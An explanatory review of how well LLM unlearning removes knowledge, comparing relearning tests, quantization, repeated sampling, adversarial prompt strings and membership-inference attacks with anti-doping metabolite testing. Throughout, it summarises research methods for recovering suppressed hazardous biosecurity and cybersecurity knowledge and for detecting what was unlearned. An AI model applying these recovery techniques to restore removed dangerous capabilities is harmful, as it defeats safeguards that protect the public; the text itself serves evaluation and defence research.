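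The model regained about 90 per cent of the accuracy it had lost in cybersecurity, 62 per cent in biosecurity and 88 per cent on dates, so most of what RMU appeared to remove was still in the weights.

### Why unrelated training can restore a fact

In Kodama and colleagues' networks, gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the weights that encoded the removed concept. Further training then moved the weights almost straight back towards their original values, even though the training data did not include the removed concept. The researchers think this happens because concepts share features, so training on one concept restores features that another also needs. This fits the higher recovery rates for groups with inputs in common. In a language model, a phrase or type of question that many facts share could have the same effect, but the researchers have not yet tested their explanation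 on larger models.

Xiao and colleagues found something similar in Llama. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most. For forget-set text, a few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and unlearning mainly changes those. Relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change along the dominant directions but much less along the minor ones. A simplified model of training gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction *k* as

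$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ*ₖ*² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. The effect of unlearning thus decays like a drug in the blood, with a separate half-life for each direction. By the time relearning has reversed 90 per cent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2 per cent along another with a hundredth of the variance.

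This suggests that a developer should direct unlearning at the minor components. Xiao and colleagues do so by subtracting the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. With plain RMU, this reduced the regain in cybersecurity only from 26.0 to 25.1 points. It helped much more when combined with MLP Breaking, which makes part of each layer's output unlike the original, and CIR, which filters dominant directions out of the training updates. Relearning raised cybersecurity accuracy from 20.2 to 37.2 per cent with these two alone, but only from 25.9 to 31.6 per cent with the minor-component method added, and in that case general knowledge was almost unaffected.

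When random directions were subtracted instead, the model regained 17.7 points, so the choice of directions matters. But by the formula, minor components only recover more slowly, and a longer relearning test might bring back more. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the training signals along these components largely cancel out, so even unlimited training could not reliably restore them.

The form of the training text can matter as much as its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model forget ten of TOFU's authors and then tested whether it could give their full names. One target question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The researchers trained the unlearned model on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked other things about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti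 was born, so it contained the names the model was supposed to have lost. The second set asked for the full names of different authors.

The second set restored more names with all three unlearning methods the researchers tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored no names, while the second set restored some within a few updates. According to Yoon and colleagues, this happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and had less effect on the name that follows it. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then produced the forgotten name after it.

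When the researchers paraphrased the forget-set questions before unlearning, so that no single phrase dominated, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps. The effect is probably strongest in data like TOFU's, where many questions follow one pattern. A negative result can still mislead, because a tester who had used only the questions about the same authors would have concluded that the model had lost the names.

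### Rounding the weights

Sometimes suppressed knowledge returns without any training. Developers often compress a model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values to save memory. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5, so the change disappears.

Unlearning tends to make small changes, because larger ones would damage the rest of the model. If it moves a weight by δ and the weights are then rounded to values *s* apart, the chance that the rounded value changes is about δ/*s*, as long as δ is smaller than *s*. If every weight moved by *s*/50, about 98 per cent would still round to the same value as before. The rest would change by a full *s*, so rounding doesn't cancel the update exactly. Rounding uses no new text, so any fact that reappears must have come from the model.

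Quantization is one of three recovery methods in Qian and colleagues' Leak-Resistant benchmark. The others are sampling the model's answers at random instead of always taking the most likely one, and repeating the key words of a question. Qian and colleagues start with *S*, the set of questions on which unlearning succeeded, and calculate

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{questions in } S \text{ that the model answers correctly after the recovery method}}{\text{all questions in } S}$$

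They conclude that unlearned knowledge remains highly vulnerable to these methods and is often easier to recover with questions that require several steps of reasoning than with direct ones.

A recovery rate, like any other score, needs a reference model for comparison. Since *S* contains only questions the model got wrong, the rate can only go up, and repeated sampling gives the model more chances to guess. If each guess has a 5 per cent chance of being right and a tester accepts any correct answer among 20, a model that knows nothing will pass 64 per cent of the time.

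### Resistance to relearning or a broken model

Low recovery does not necessarily mean that the knowledge has gone. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B a short relearning test, with 50 documents from the WMDP forget corpus. These are some of the results for biosecurity:

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
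|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | – | 65.7% |
| Align-then-unlearn | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

A short course of training restored almost nothing after align-then-unlearn because that method had removed nothing. It also restored nothing after gradient ascent, because that method had damaged the model so badly that it was close to guessing on every subject. It is hard to say whether such a model still contains the knowledge, since it may be too damaged for brief training to bring anything back.

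TRIAGE tries to tell these cases apart by measuring how unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to different texts. For each weight, it calculates how strongly the loss responds to a small change in that weight, then squares the result and averages it over a collection of texts. If *F* is the list of these averages for the original model and *F*′ the list for the unlearned one, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert F - F' \rVert}{\lVert F \rVert} \times 100\%$$

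Ataee and Triantafillou calculate this shift for the forget set, for related material that the model should keep, and for general text. RMU's shifts were 7.1, 6.0 and 0.2 per cent respectively, so it changed the right area but affected neighbouring knowledge almost as much as the forget set. Gradient ascent shifted general text by 15.3 per cent, more than it shifted the forget set, which is a sign of collapse. A shift near zero on all three suggests the method did little.

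Among the eight versions that had not collapsed, those with larger shifts on the forget set also regained more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76. This is partly because a model can regain only what it has lost. For all five methods that had removed something without wrecking the model, the model regained about 95 per cent or more of the lost accuracy, averaged over biosecurity and cybersecurity. The shift therefore seems to indicate how much a method suppressed rather than how well the suppression lasts.

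Ataee and Triantafillou do not describe a split like Deeb and Roger's for their relearning test, so some of the regained accuracy could be new learning. As a rough check, the same training raised biosecurity accuracy by less than one point in the models that had lost nothing, so those models learned few new answers from the documents. RMU's model could still have learned some of the old answers again from the documents. It regained less of its biosecurity accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' stricter test, although the two studies also used different settings.

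### Why RMU does well on one test and badly on another

Two tests of residual knowledge rank RMU and gradient ascent in opposite order. In Goel and colleagues' audit, RMU left the least residual information, only 0.08 bits on Llama, and gradient ascent left the most. In Ataee and Triantafillou's test, relearning restored 0.27 in accuracy after RMU, averaged over biosecurity and cybersecurity, which was nearly everything lost in unlearning. It restored nothing after gradient ascent.

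The models explain little of this, since both results for RMU come from 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The data differ much more. The audit's forget set consisted of invented authors that the models had learned about through a little fine-tuning, while WMDP covers broad subjects that Llama had learned from many sources in its original training. The tests also differ, since the audit measures whether activations reveal that a text was in the forget set, and the relearning test measures whether the model can answer questions about a subject again.

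RMU may also have an advantage in the audit because it acts directly on the activations that the audit measures. Its low score is still a little odd, since pushing all forget-set text towards one random vector should make that text easy for a classifier to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' loss test, text forgotten with RMU was indeed among the easiest to identify.

The audit generally predicts how easily knowledge can be recovered. Goel and colleagues compared residual information with the success of a fine-tuning attack and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 for the three families of models. That accounts for between a third and a half of the variation, so a method could score well on the audit and still let the knowledge be relearned easily.

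The two results for RMU are therefore compatible. The audit gives only a lower bound on the knowledge left in the model, so a low result doesn't show that little is left, just as a negative blood test doesn't rule out a positive urine test on the same day. Recovery in a well-controlled relearning test shows that knowledge remains, but no single negative result can show that it is absent. A developer who ran only the audit would have picked RMU as the most thorough of the five methods, while one who ran only the relearning test would have concluded that RMU removed almost nothing.

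## What a trace proves, and what can produce a false one

The argument's fourth premise is that the traces count against a claim of removal. Some clearly do. If a model gives the removed fact when someone rewords the question, the developer can't claim to have removed it. It is less clear whether the claim fails when a classifier can detect from a model's activations that a text was in the forget set, or when a model answers a few more questions correctly than a tester expected.

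Anti-doping laboratories also interpret traces. A 2025 study of LGD-4033, the muscle-building drug from the detection-window experiment, shows how much a positive result can leave unproven.

### Three metabolites of LGD-4033

LGD-4033 works by activating the androgen receptor, the protein through which testosterone acts. *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine* measured how strongly the drug and three of its metabolites each activated this receptor in human prostate cells.

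M5b, the long-lasting metabolite that laboratories prefer to test for, had a clear effect only at the highest dose. M2c, which also lasts a long time, was about as active as LGD-4033 itself, but needed roughly 4.5 times the concentration to reach half its maximum effect. M8 blocked the receptor, which weakened the effects of both LGD-4033 and a natural hormone. How long a metabolite lasts is therefore a poor guide to what it does. Urine that contains only M5b shows that LGD-4033 was once in the body, but M5b itself does little to build muscle.

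Detecting a metabolite doesn't show where it came from either. A small amount of M5b can be left over from deliberate use, or it can come from a tiny recent dose that the athlete took unknowingly, through a contaminated supplement or intimate contact with a user. Athletes have challenged positive tests on these grounds. The researchers also warn that someone could start selling M2c as a drug in its own right, which would add another possible source.

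The researchers propose testing for M8 as well, because it disappears within days, so finding it points to recent intake. It was detectable for up to 120 hours after a single 50-microgram dose and for up to 192 hours after five such doses. It never appeared after a single dose of 1 or 10 micrograms, although the long-term metabolite remained detectable until the end of the experiment.

M5b without M8 can mean either older use or a very small recent dose, the kind that contamination most easily explains. M5b with M8 means recent intake, but no urine test can distinguish an athlete who took 50 micrograms on purpose from one who swallowed the same amount by accident. The evidence that M8 indicates recent intake also comes from only a few volunteers.

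### What a trace means for privacy, copyright and safety

Likewise, finding a trace in a language model does not by itself establish whether the trace still has any effect or where it came from. The trace may let someone recover the removed fact or restore a harmful ability. Or it may show only that certain data were once in the training set, or that the developer removed something.

The residual information that Goel and colleagues measured resembles M5b, because it persists but doesn't reveal the removed text. Knowledge that returns after a little training on other material is more like M2c. Some changes in a model may have no effect. In Qwen3-32B, Ataee and Triantafillou found that their measure of how unlearning had shifted the model disagreed with tests of its behaviour. They say they can't tell from their data whether the behavioural tests missed something or the shift didn't affect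 behaviour.

Which traces matter for privacy depends on what a person objects to. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone who never consented to the use of their data may not object to what a model infers from the data of people who did. That person needs to know whether their own data still influence the model. Someone with a secret cares about what the model reveals, and even a wrong guess about a person's health can violate their privacy. A trace of past use can also do harm by itself, as with the patients whose records trained a diagnosis model.

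Copyright protects the expression in a work, not the facts in it. A publisher may have a claim if a model produces passages that are substantially similar to a novel, but not if it only states facts about the book. In US law, the plaintiff also has to prove copying, and independent creation is a defence. A trace showing that the novel was in the training data would help prove copying, even if the model could no longer quote a line of it.

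For dangerous knowledge, the harm depends on what the model can do, whether it learned a method of attack from a paper in the forget set or worked it out from chemistry textbooks. A trace that shows only that the paper was once in the training data does little harm, but a trace that lets a user restore the ability with brief training can do a great deal, at least if the developer has published the weights.

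### Traces of the removal itself

The body often makes metabolites while getting rid of a drug, so they are partly by-products of removal. Unlearning can also leave by-products, which a model retrained without the forget set would not have.

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to distinguish original models from versions that had lost the hazardous knowledge in WMDP through RMU or NPO. The classifiers used either the models' written answers or their internal activations. They were over 90 per cent accurate even when the prompts had nothing to do with the removed material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. The signs were clearest in the activations just before the model produces its next word. A classifier trained on one model also worked well on others.

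If unlearned models are rare, most of the models flagged by a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy can be false positives. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have undergone unlearning and the classifier is wrong about 10 per cent of each kind. It would correctly flag 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 990, so one flag in twelve would be right. Checking many answers from each model would help, as long as the classifier didn't make the same mistake every time.

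Finding out what a developer removed is harder. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) took copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and had each copy unlearn one question and its answer. In their test, FUMA, an attacker receives an unlearned model and five questions, and has to pick the question that the model unlearned. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded.

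| What the attacker uses | Questions on various subjects | Questions on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a random guess) | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| The model's written answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| The model's loss, best version | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the added weights relative to the rest | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The gradient measures how strongly a question would push the weights to change. An attacker needs the weights to calculate it. Attackers without them did no better than chance, as the difference was only two or three points, which means little with about a hundred models. With the weights, the best attack also worked without a short list. When the researchers tried this on 30 models, the attack found the right question among 2,878 for 90 per cent of them.

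However, that attack compares the rest of the model with a small set of added weights, in which the researchers had carried out the unlearning to save storage. If a developer merged the added weights into the others before publishing, an attacker could make the comparison only if they also had the original model. The attack that doesn't need the comparison was right only 35 to 40 per cent of the time.

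The two studies' results are consistent if larger removals leave clearer signs. Chen and colleagues' models had lost a wide area of knowledge, and their output statistics could also be used to tell whether a question belonged to the forget set. The models in FUMA had lost a single answer. When Deepak and colleagues made models unlearn up to 20 questions on one subject, their gradient attack picked out the unlearned material by a much wider margin.

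A successful attack of this kind can reveal that the training data contained something sensitive about a person, or what a company has decided its model should not discuss, even though it doesn't recover the answer. Retraining would avoid these by-products, but not every risk. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts removed data even after retraining from scratch, if the attacker can obtain output probabilities from the models before and after the removal. The trace is then in the difference between the two models, so testing only the new one could not find it.

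### Correct answers that are not leaks

A model can also give the right answer without holding the removed fact, either by guessing or by inferring the answer from material that the developer never meant to remove. A retrained reference model does both, so its score shows how many correct answers to expect when nothing of the fact is left.

Suppose a tester asks 100 questions about removed facts, first as multiple choice and then in a form that requires a written answer. These figures are invented:

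| | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 60% |
| Unlearned model | 33% | 12% |
| Reference model | 30% | 2% |
| Unlearned score as a share of the original | 41% | 20% |
| The same share after subtracting the reference score from both | 6% | 17% |

The raw score was 33 per cent on the multiple-choice test and 12 per cent on the written test, so the leak looked more than twice as large on the multiple-choice test. After subtraction, the leak was three points (33 minus 30) on the multiple-choice test and ten points (12 minus 2) on the written test. With 100 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of three points, but not one of ten.

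The reason for subtracting follows from a simple model of the scores. Let *r* be the reference model's score and *k* the share of the removed facts that another model holds. That model answers the facts it holds correctly, and does as well as the reference model on the rest. Its score is

$$s = k + (1-k)\,r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s-r}{1-r}$$

If *o* and *u* are the scores of the original and unlearned models, dividing the unlearned model's *k* by the original's gives the share of the knowledge that remains:

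$$\frac{u-r}{o-r}$$

On MUSE's news articles, the original model scored 63.9, the NPO model 54.6 and the reference model 33.1. The NPO model's score is 70 per cent of the original model's after the reference score is subtracted from both, compared with 85 per cent without the subtraction. The 70 per cent figure is approximate because MUSE measures overlap with the right answer instead of marking answers right or wrong.

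The formula assumes that the unlearned model still guesses as well as the reference model. If unlearning has made it refuse or produce gibberish, its score can fall below *r*, which makes the share negative. Such a score is a sign of the removal itself, because a model that never saw the material would have got some of the answers right. It doesn't mean that the removal was more thorough than retraining.

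A reference model can do better than guessing. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something that resembles him, because people had shared their own photographs of him, for example from Disney World. So if a developer removed copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse from another model and its output still resembled him, that wouldn't prove that the drawings had left a trace.

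Comparison with a retrained model also has limits. In a copyright case, a company might retrain its model without the plaintiff's work and argue that a similar output proves independent creation. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies of the work, or works derived from it, may remain in the training data. A different output would not prove copying either, since two models trained on the same data can respond differently to the same prompt. A tester with enough compute should therefore train several reference models and check whether the unlearned model's score lies outside their range.

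Subtraction also doesn't suit every claim. It discounts whatever the model could have inferred from other sources, which is right if the developer promised to remove the influence of particular data. A developer who promised that a model can't help to build a weapon should correct only for lucky guesses, because a model that can work out the method is still dangerous even if the reference model could work it out too.

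### Tests that teach the answer

A test can also add to the model the information it appears to detect. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, then tested it on other questions from the same set. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so its original training data didn't include these authors. Its accuracy on the held-out questions still improved significantly.

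Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns that the questions share. Practice with multiple choice may also have helped. Either way, a relearning test can mislead even when the tester trains on some facts and tests others, because some of the gain may come from new learning. Testers can correct for this by giving a reference model the same training and subtracting its gain. In Kodama and colleagues' experiment, the network that started from random weights served as the reference.

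Some gains are too large to be explained by new learning. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's score on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent after unlearning with RMU, then rose to 62.4 per cent after training on only five examples from the retain set. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have been there already.

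Prompts can inject information too. One attack searches for a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that, when placed before a question, makes an unlearned model answer it. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or roughly 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 1,430 bits would be enough to encode answers that score 55 per cent on some 1,300 four-option questions. The string itself could therefore contain those answers.

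The string's capacity alone doesn't show that it does. The attack builds the string from fewer than ten questions, so the answers to the other 1,290 or so would have to come from a model. Feng and colleagues tried to show that this can happen by overfitting a small Llama model to the biosecurity questions and using it and seven of the questions to find a string. When they placed the string before questions to the ordinary version of the model, accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

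The string may have carried answers over from the overfitted model, or it may only have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had. A string built without the overfitted model would have helped distinguish these explanations. The ordinary model gained 14 points without having undergone any unlearning, so a similar gain in an unlearned model is poor evidence that removed knowledge has returned.

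The score also depends on the form of the answer. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9 per cent when it only had to choose a letter, but 26.3 per cent when Feng and colleagues checked what it wrote. A string that mainly helps a model pick letters would be of little use to someone who wants instructions.

One way to limit such false positives is to compare the length of the prompt with the length of what comes out. The adversarial compression ratio of a text is

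$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{length of the text}}{\text{length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it}}$$

If a 10-token prompt makes a model produce a particular 100-token passage word for word, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 10, and the prompt is probably too short to have supplied the passage. Feng and colleagues treat a positive result as strong evidence that the information is present. They treat a negative result as inconclusive because a model can hold a fact without having memorised any text that states it.

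*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) raises a different objection to relearning tests, arguing that further training produces a new model instead of probing the unlearned one. Its own test changes only the prompt, by emphasising key words, and always takes the model's most likely next word. This recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as sampling answers at random. This prompt-only test suits a model that people can reach only through a company's website. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can train the model further, so the knowledge that brief training restores is part of the risk.

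### When the user supplies the removed fact

A harder case is when the user puts the removed fact in the prompt and the model then uses it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this defeats unlearning as a way to control what a model can do. In their example, a tiger is a big, striped cat and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has the concepts of cats and stripes, so a user who supplies the definition can get it to reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the concept of stripes too, and the model would then do worse on zebras.

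Retraining from scratch doesn't help, because a model that never learned about tigers can still follow a definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters that check requests and answers. They admit that filters are imperfect and that a refusal can show a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing.

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) regard the same ability as worth protecting. A user may want help with their own records or a pasted book chapter after the developer has removed that material from the model. The researchers tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, and all six damaged this ability. One prompt stated that the invented author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi and asked where she grew up. A small Gemma model answered Tokyo after NPO and produced a string of meaningless syllables after RMU.

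Their remedy penalizes the model during unlearning whenever its answers to questions that come with the fact differ from the original model's. The table shows the Gemma model's scores before and after adding the penalty, on a scale from 0 to 1, as judged by another language model. UNDIAL trains a model towards altered predictions for the forget set.

| Method | Fact not in the prompt | Fact in the prompt |
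|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |

With RMU, the gain barely weakened forgetting. Peng and colleagues describe the effect on forgetting as marginal in general, but with NPO the score on removed facts rose by about a third, which a developer with strict obligations might not accept.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument, and Peng and colleagues limit theirs to harmless but protected material. If the claim is that a model no longer holds a fact, using a copy supplied in the prompt isn't a failure, because a reference model would do the same. A model that can't repeat a fact from its prompt differs from the reference model, which could reveal that the fact was removed. An attacker could paste in candidate facts one at a time and look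 for the one that produces nonsense.

Shumailov and colleagues' worry still applies to dangerous knowledge, but how serious it is depends on how much the user has to supply. A user who must paste in an entire method already has it, so the model can only help them understand it and carry it out. Bogen and colleagues point out that this help can be enough, for example if a user has a recipe for a toxic molecule but can't follow it until the model explains the difficult steps. Unlearning the recipe wouldn't prevent this, because the model could explain those steps using ordinary chemistry.

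## What range of tests a removal claim should state

Unlearning differs from drug testing most clearly in what happens over time. The body keeps clearing a metabolite after the drug has gone, so a laboratory that can find the metabolite today may find nothing next month. A model's weights are numbers in a file, and they stay the same until someone changes them. If someone can recover a fact from an unlearned model today, the fact will still be in the same file in ten years, when people will probably know better ways to extract it.

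Changing the weights doesn't necessarily help either. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave several models further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Models that had undergone circuit breaking, which pushes the activations for dangerous text away from their original values, quickly regained the knowledge of biological threats that it had suppressed. The researchers had filtered most of that material out of other models' training data, and the Wikipedia articles made no difference to those models.

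A removal claim can therefore state the range of access paths, effort and sensitivity tested, but it can't state a window in days as a drug test can. Effort means the number of queries, or the steps and tokens of further training. Sensitivity means the lowest rate of leaking that the test would probably have found, which is roughly equivalent to a drug test's cut-off.

### How many answers to sample

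A chatbot usually picks each word at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Many unlearning tests instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word and yields a single answer. A fact that appears in one of every hundred chatbot answers will almost never show up in such a test.

If a fact leaks in a share *p* of sampled answers, the chance of at least one leak in *n* independent samples is

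$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a leak rate of 1 per cent, one sample finds the leak 1 per cent of the time, 100 samples find it 63 per cent of the time, and 300 find it 95 per cent of the time. The same formula shows what a clean result means. If a tester finds no leaks in *n* samples, the highest leak rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

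The limit is about 1 per cent for 300 samples and about 0.1 per cent for 3,000. The true rate could be anything below the limit, including zero. One leak among the 300 samples would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed testing unlearned models in this way and applied such a bound to a version of Llama 2 whose developers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. The greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone. When they sampled answers and counted those containing the right keyword, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. The measured rates were lower than those limits, but sampling did produce correct answers.

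Many benchmarks grade an answer from 0 to 1 instead of marking it as a leak or not. For these, Scholten and colleagues use a bound that covers every possible threshold at once. To the share of answers observed above a threshold, it adds

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where *α* is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. With 300 samples, *ε* is 7 percentage points, so a perfectly clean result limits the leak rate only to 7 per cent. Getting down to 1 per cent would take about 15,000 samples. A developer who decides in advance what counts as a leak can use the yes-or-no formula and needs only 300.

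Each limit applies to one question in one wording. Suppose a tester samples 300 answers to each of the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set and finds no leaks. Because any of the 400 limits could be wrong, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that every question leaks less than about 3 per cent of the time. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 900 answers per question. Asking 300 different questions once each takes far fewer answers, but it limits only the average leak rate across questions, so one question in 200 could still leak every time.

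The limit also depends on how the tester samples. A common setting, top-*p*, restricts each choice to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to *p*. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked a model that had undergone NPO for the name of an invented author born in Tel Aviv. With top-*p* at 0.2, even the most revealing of 128 answers named the wrong person. With top-*p* at 1, which allows every word, one of the answers gave the removed name, Moshe Ben-David. Samples at the lower setting are often near copies of the greedy answer, so even many of them prove little about other settings.

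The researchers also measured how leaks accumulate. The table gives the share of questions on TOFU's invented authors for which at least one answer implied the truth, with top-*p* at 1. RULE, the researchers' own method, samples answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

| | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29% | 64% | 89% |
| Retrained reference model | 17% | 38% | 62% |
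| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 26% | 57% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 48% | 75% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

With 128 attempts, a model that never saw the authors gets 62 per cent of the questions right at least once, so most of NPO's 75 per cent is guessing. After correcting for this reference model, NPO kept roughly 31 per cent of the original knowledge when judged on one answer and 47 per cent when judged on 128, so the one-answer test overstated the removal even after the correction. RULE has the opposite problem, because it scores so far below the reference model that someone could tell the material had been removed.

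Reporting the sampling settings matters more than using them as a defence. As one remedy, Scholten and colleagues propose turning off random sampling when the model is confident of its answer. A company can enforce this on its own website, but anyone who downloads the weights can turn random sampling back on.

### Which questions to ask

Lizzo and Heck want benchmarks to test unlearning at three levels, each more demanding than the one before:

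1. In-distribution forgetting: the model fails on the original forget-set questions.
2. Access-path generalisation: it also fails when the tester changes the form of a question but keeps its meaning, for example with a paraphrase, a translation or another script.
3. Adversarial recoverability: it still fails when someone deliberately tries to recover the information, through specially built prompts, extraction attacks or relearning.

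Most benchmarks stop at the first level. The levels are a useful order for testing, but they combine the kind of question with the effort behind it. Sampling 3,000 answers to an ordinary question takes more effort than trying one translation, yet it belongs to the first level. Deduction from the remaining facts doesn't fit neatly into any level, because the person asking may use only ordinary questions about other facts. A tested range avoids this problem because it lists paths and effort separately.

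Testing every path is impractical, but a narrow claim needs only a narrow test, and Lizzo and Heck let the claim determine which paths are relevant. Running the queries often takes little work. A small model can generate 300 answers of 50 words to each of 400 questions, six million words in total, within hours on a single modern graphics processor. Writing good questions and assembling data for relearning tests usually take more work.

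Good test questions have to cover what the model had learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confess What You Know* that a person who asks for their data to be removed can't see which details the model has memorised. The request may leave out facts the model learned and include others it didn't.

To test the effect, they took 15 questions about each of 20 TOFU authors and trained a model on ten of the questions for each author. In one run, a simulated removal request covered five of those ten. In a second run, it also covered the five questions left out of training. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the right answer before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

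| | Before | Request covers known facts only | Request also covers unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known facts left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the facts left out of the request became only slightly less likely than facts about unrelated authors. Their drop in likelihood therefore came mostly from general damage, and forgetting one fact about a person hardly affected other facts about that person. A tester who took questions only from the request would have missed these left-out facts. In the second run, adding facts that the model had never learned damaged its knowledge of other authors much more and made little difference to the facts it was supposed to forget.

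Kim and colleagues therefore build the list from the model itself. They prompt it for facts about a person and break the answers into small facts. Donald Trump's economics degree from the Wharton School, for example, combines several details that can be separate questions. They then prompt again for anything missing and keep the facts that recur consistently across samples. The list shows what the model will output about someone, whether or not it is true, but not which document it came from. A tester can use the list to write questions, much as Shah and colleagues did with their maps of a model's knowledge. The list has to be built before unlearning, while the original model is still available.

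The consistency check discards facts that the model gives only occasionally, so it can miss rare leaks. A fact that appears in 5 per cent of answers has a 40 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten samples, and even then it will look inconsistent. Yet a user who asks 300 times would get it about 15 times. A tester worried about rare leaks should keep such facts on the list if other records show that they are true.

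Indirect questions need checking too. Qian and colleagues had a separate language model break each of theirs down into simple facts, and they discarded the question if those facts didn't match the ones they had started from. They also rejected questions with several valid answers, such as one asking for "a country associated with this person". Because their results varied so much between forms of question, a claim should report results for each form separately instead of averaging them.

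### How much further training to try

A relearning result needs a reference model for comparison, because further training can teach any model the removed fact. For broad subjects such as biology, the closest thing to a retrained reference model is one whose developers filtered the subject out of its training data from the start.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the main training data. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text on those subjects. The models were still substantially resistant after this training. Earlier safeguards, which developers had applied after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

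Later experiments give very different figures. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters on data without most medical documents, then measured how much medical text would undo the effect of the filtering. They also tried suppressing medical knowledge throughout the original training by taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences instead of words.

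| Model | Measure of recovery | Training on the removed subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9-billion-parameter language model, filtered (O'Brien and colleagues) | Accuracy on questions about biological threats | Still resisted after 305 million tokens |
| 1-billion-parameter language model, filtered (Glarou and Jaggi) | Prediction error on medical articles | Recovered after 0.10 million tokens |
| The same model with RMU added | Prediction error on medical articles | Recovered after 0.15 million tokens |
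| The same size of model, with filtering and suppression | Prediction error on medical articles | Recovered after 2.09 million tokens |
| 3-billion-parameter protein model, filtered (Maiwald and colleagues) | Prediction error on viral proteins | Recovered after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor |

The two filtered language models differ by a factor of about 3,000 in how much training they needed to recover. They also differ in size and subject, but the different measures of recovery probably explain much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, before it has learned many of the facts in them. The computation needed to restore the protein models also depended on the measure. At the largest size, restoring the ability to predict the effects of mutations took less than half as much computation as restoring the ability to predict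 the sequences themselves. A claim such as "withstood a million tokens" therefore means little without a definition of recovery.

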